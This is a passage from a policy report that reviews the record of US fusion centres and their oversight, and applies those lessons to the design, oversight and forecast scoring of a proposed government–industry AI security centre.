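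### The replies

DHS called the investigation out of date and misleading. According to Government Executive, its spokesman said the investigators had relied on limited data, DHS had already fixed many of the problems, and the committee had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee, complained that the investigators had not read the finished reports that Washington analysts wrote using the centres' raw information. He credited the centres with hundreds of tips and leads that fed into current FBI investigations.

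Eight associations of police and state officials, including the centres' own association, said the subcommittee had failed to understand that states own the centres and that the centres deal with all crimes. Thomas O'Reilly, a former Justice Department official, compared the centres to an interstate highway, which the federal government builds for long journeys but local people also use for short ones. He also pointed out that the centres had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports of suspicious activity in a year.

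The best of these objections is that the investigators mainly studied what DHS officers sent to Washington. If an analyst in Denver phoned the local FBI office with a useful number plate, the call would not appear among the 610 drafts. The figures therefore cannot show that the centres were useless to local police, but they do show that the federal reporting system worked badly. The complaint about old data does not change that, because the investigators read the drafts from a whole 13-month period and did not pick out the worst. O'Reilly's 25,000 reports are weaker evidence, since a properly vetted report may not help anyone.

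The high cancellation rate is partly a good sign, because privacy, civil liberties and legal staff stopped drafts that should never have been released. But their reviews also delayed good reports.

The House Homeland Security Committee's Republican staff did their own study, which the committee announced in *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013). They visited 32 centres and were much more positive about the network's value, but thought it should work more cohesively and wanted better evidence of what it contributed. The two investigations disagreed more about the centres' value than about whether that value could be demonstrated.

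### From audits to cuts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked DHS in 2010 to develop standard measures of the centres' results. DHS agreed, and its *2013 Fusion Center Assessment* described the annual assessments as part of an "objective basis" for demonstrating the centres' value.

That year's 78 centres scored an average of about 92 out of 100. The score mostly measured whether a centre had suitable policies and procedures for receiving, analysing and passing on threat information. A centre with an excellent written plan for sending warnings could therefore score well without sending a useful warning. GAO interviewed staff at ten centres for a later audit and found that DHS still needed to account more accurately for the federal money that reached fusion centres. *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), by the House committee's staff, again made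 recommendations on funding, analysis and access to federal systems.

In June 2020 an activist group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published about 270 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police forces, fusion centres and related bodies. A hacker had taken them from Netsential, a small web company in Houston that many of the centres used. The files included bank account numbers, officers' contact details and pictures of suspects. They also included bulletins about that summer's protests against police violence, revealing information that official reports had not disclosed. An AI centre that let one contractor store several developers' test results would run the same risk with more dangerous material.

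In 2025 DHS planned to cut its intelligence office, which supports the centres, from about 1,000 staff to 275, CBS News reported. DHS told Jewish Insider (2025) that it had found "redundant positions and non-critical programs" in the office. Police groups and the fusion centres' association warned that the cuts could weaken their ability to share information and respond to threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Warned to Avoid Deep Intelligence Cuts by Law Enforcement* (2025). DHS paused the plan that July, but the office has since shrunk dramatically, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. The fusion centres' association spent $50,000 in a year lobbying on legislation to reform the office.

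After two decades of federal support, there was still no agreed public measure that could show whether DHS was right that many of the jobs were unnecessary or the police were right that they needed them.

### Why the centres disappointed

The centres never had a narrow purpose to measure themselves against. They began with terrorism, but it is rare, so most had little of it to study and expanded to cover any crime or hazard. This made sense for a police chief dealing with drug crime, but it also meant that almost any report counted as relevant and nobody could say when a centre had failed. Their scope is still growing. In July 2026, *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security*, by DHS and the association of local health officials (NACCHO), encouraged the centres to bring in public health departments.

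An AI centre could easily go the same way. Suppose Congress creates one to study biological misuse and model theft. A year later, officials ask it about deepfakes, then chip smuggling, then threats to data centres. Soon an analyst is reading the social media posts of people who oppose a new data centre because of its noise and water use. This would help the member company building the data centre, and it would break no rules if the centre's charter were vague enough.

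DHS also encouraged its officers to write too much. It gave them only about a week of training before sending them to report on Americans, and it treated the number of reports as a sign of success. Officers who repeatedly filed useless or improper drafts faced no penalty. An AI centre that cited 5,000 reports from developers as evidence of success would be making a similar mistake, because a developer can raise that number by lowering the threshold of its filters.

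Responsibility was also split between DHS, which paid for part of the work, and the states, which ran the centres but did not always supervise them closely. In Maine, a state police detective named George Loder complained that the state's centre was keeping improper records, including on people who had protested against a power company's new transmission line. He then lost his post and sued. In 2022 a federal jury awarded him $300,000 for retaliation. The jury had to decide whether his superiors had punished him for raising the allegations, not whether all of them were true.

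Involving companies would make this problem worse in an AI centre. If a warning about a biology model came out three months late, the host could blame the developer for sending poor data, and the developer could blame the host for not acting on it sooner. The founding agreement should therefore name one official who answers for each assessment and each warning.

### Who could check an AI centre

Several bodies could oversee a centre in Washington, but the Trump administration has weakened some of them, and each would see only part of the centre's work.

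| Overseer | What it can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional committees | Hold secret hearings, demand documents, cut the budget | They often depend on agencies to tell them what to ask about |
| GAO | Audit results and spending for Congress | Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits |
| Inspectors general | Investigate an agency from inside and subpoena documents from outsiders | President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 |
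| Privacy and civil liberties officers | Stop improper reports before they go out | DHS dismissed most of its civil rights office in March 2025 |
| Courts | Order an agency to obey the law or pay damages | Someone must know enough to sue |
| The public, through published summaries | Compare a centre's claims with events | The centre chooses what to publish |

The House and Senate intelligence committees are formally in the strongest position to oversee the centre. Federal law requires the President to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and their members can read an assessment together with its sources. But if the Commerce Department hosted the centre, other committees would have the main claim to do so, and few of their members may have seen the secret evidence. Congress could settle this in advance by choosing a lead committee in each chamber. It could also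 require the centre to report every time it gives a company secret intelligence.

An inspector general can read drafts, emails and complaints that a committee might never hear about. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the President broke the law by dismissing the inspectors general without proper notice, but she did not reinstate them. Their successors can still do good work, but they would need some courage to report that the centre had altered an estimate to suit the White House.

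GAO is better placed to make that kind of finding because it does not work for the President, who cannot simply dismiss its head. Its auditors routinely examine whether programmes achieve anything, and they have done so for fusion centres for more than a decade. A law creating an AI centre could give cleared GAO staff an explicit right to see the centre's files. The membership agreement could extend that right to whatever companies submit and to their own records of what they chose not to submit.

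Privacy officers would have to work inside the centre, because an audit two years later cannot undo a report that named an innocent chatbot user. The 188 cancelled drafts suggest that such reviewers can be effective. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be less useful, because its remit is mainly counter-terrorism and the President removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one member.

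Courts mostly act late, and a user whose conversation a developer passed to the centre would probably never find out. Judges usually refuse to hear cases from people who can only suspect that an agency has watched them. Loder could sue because he knew what had happened to him, and the open-meeting lawsuits over the commission on AI also depended on outsiders knowing that it existed. A centre should therefore protect employees who complain, including company secondees, whose employers could otherwise recall them.

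Published summaries would cost the least. Each year, a centre could release its membership, its spending, the number of warnings it withdrew, its scores on old forecasts and its list of questions, with only a count of the secret ones. CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing test results, which suggests that the law should require these summaries so that the host cannot drop them in a bad year.

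### What to measure

The best measure of a warning is what somebody did because of it. The centre could ask each recipient what decision the warning led to, when they made it, and what they would have done otherwise. A useful answer would be "We closed 40 accounts that we had thought were unconnected", rather than "We found the briefing valuable". An auditor could then check the dates in a sample of answers. Outsiders would learn more from this than from the arrest totals of Britain's financial-crime taskforce.

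Speed is easier to measure. The centre would record the time from when a developer's report arrives to when the last company that needs the warning has a version its engineers can use. It should publish the slowest cases as well as the typical one. If 18 of 20 warnings take two days and the other two take three months, the median is still two days, but the two late warnings may have been the important ones. Measuring only speed would reward mistakes like the one in Illinois, so the centre would also have to count the warnings it withdrew.

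A conflict of interest should show up in what the centre finds about its own members. An auditor could list the serious safety and security failures at member companies that became known during the year, from any source, and check how many the centre had already identified. If it had identified only one of eight, its reports about foreign hackers would not make up for the seven it missed. Counting adverse findings would be less informative, because a centre could meet a quota with trivial complaints.

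Reviewers could also check for dissent, because the centre would keep the probability each analyst gave before the final meeting and the reasons for any later change. If a year of assessments contains no disagreement about China, either the evidence was unusually clear or analysts had stopped voicing disagreement. Reviewers could also use the records to check whether dissenters were right more often than the majority.

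### Scoring ten forecasts

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, published a method of scoring weather forecasts in 1950. It works for any question that will have a yes-or-no answer. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25.

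Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, an analyst gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100 per cent, and to 0.25 if she hedges at 50 per cent.

In this invented example, a centre makes ten forecasts for the next six months, five about threats to its members and five about Chinese progress.

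| Will this happen within six months? | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second developer finds the same hackers among its users | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attackers exploit a particular software flaw | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A named criminal group switches to a downloadable model | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Intruders get into a member's data centre | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A stolen frontier model appears online | 10% | No | 0.01 |
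| A Chinese model matches the best American one on an agreed coding test | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| A Chinese laboratory beats its own best model on that test | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The gap on an agreed cyber test falls below three months | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A named laboratory trains a large model only on Chinese chips | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A new Chinese data centre opens on time | 40% | No | 0.16 |

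The squared gaps add up to 1.93, so the Brier score is 0.193. That beats 0.25, so the centre could truthfully say it did better than guessing. But three of the ten events happened, and someone who said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.21, nearly as well. A fair comparison would use the rate at which similar events happened in earlier years, since nobody knows this year's rate in advance.

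The centre scored 0.038 on its threat forecasts, which is excellent, but 0.348 on its China forecasts, which is worse than if it had forecast 50 per cent every time. Its China forecasts averaged 64 per cent, but only one of the five events happened, so the centre expected much more Chinese progress than there was. If its members had been arguing against new rules because China was too close, an inspector would want to read the drafts.

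The misses could also be bad luck. If the probabilities in the five China forecasts had been right and the events were independent, there was about a 5 per cent chance that at most one would happen. The events are not independent, because a chip shortage could delay several at once, so a run of misses is more likely than that. Fifty forecasts over a few years would be much better evidence than five.

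Some evidence suggests that intelligence analysts can do well under this kind of scoring. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were accurate on the whole and, if anything, slightly too cautious.

A centre could still inflate its score by choosing easy questions, so an outsider such as GAO should choose some of them. A successful warning can also worsen the centre's score. If the centre forecasts an 80 per cent chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and the warning leads everyone to repair it in time, the forecast gets a bad score of 0.64. The centre could avoid this by forecasting what will happen if nobody acts, and leaving the question unscored if somebody does.

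Scoring forecasts can also test whether fusion is worthwhile. Before they meet, government analysts and company staff would each write down their own probabilities, and the centre would later score both sets alongside the joint forecast. If, over three years, the government analysts score 0.19 alone and the joint forecasts score 0.14 (lower is better), working together has probably improved the judgements. If the joint forecasts also score 0.19, the companies' evidence may still be valuable, but there is little reason for company staff to help write the conclusions.
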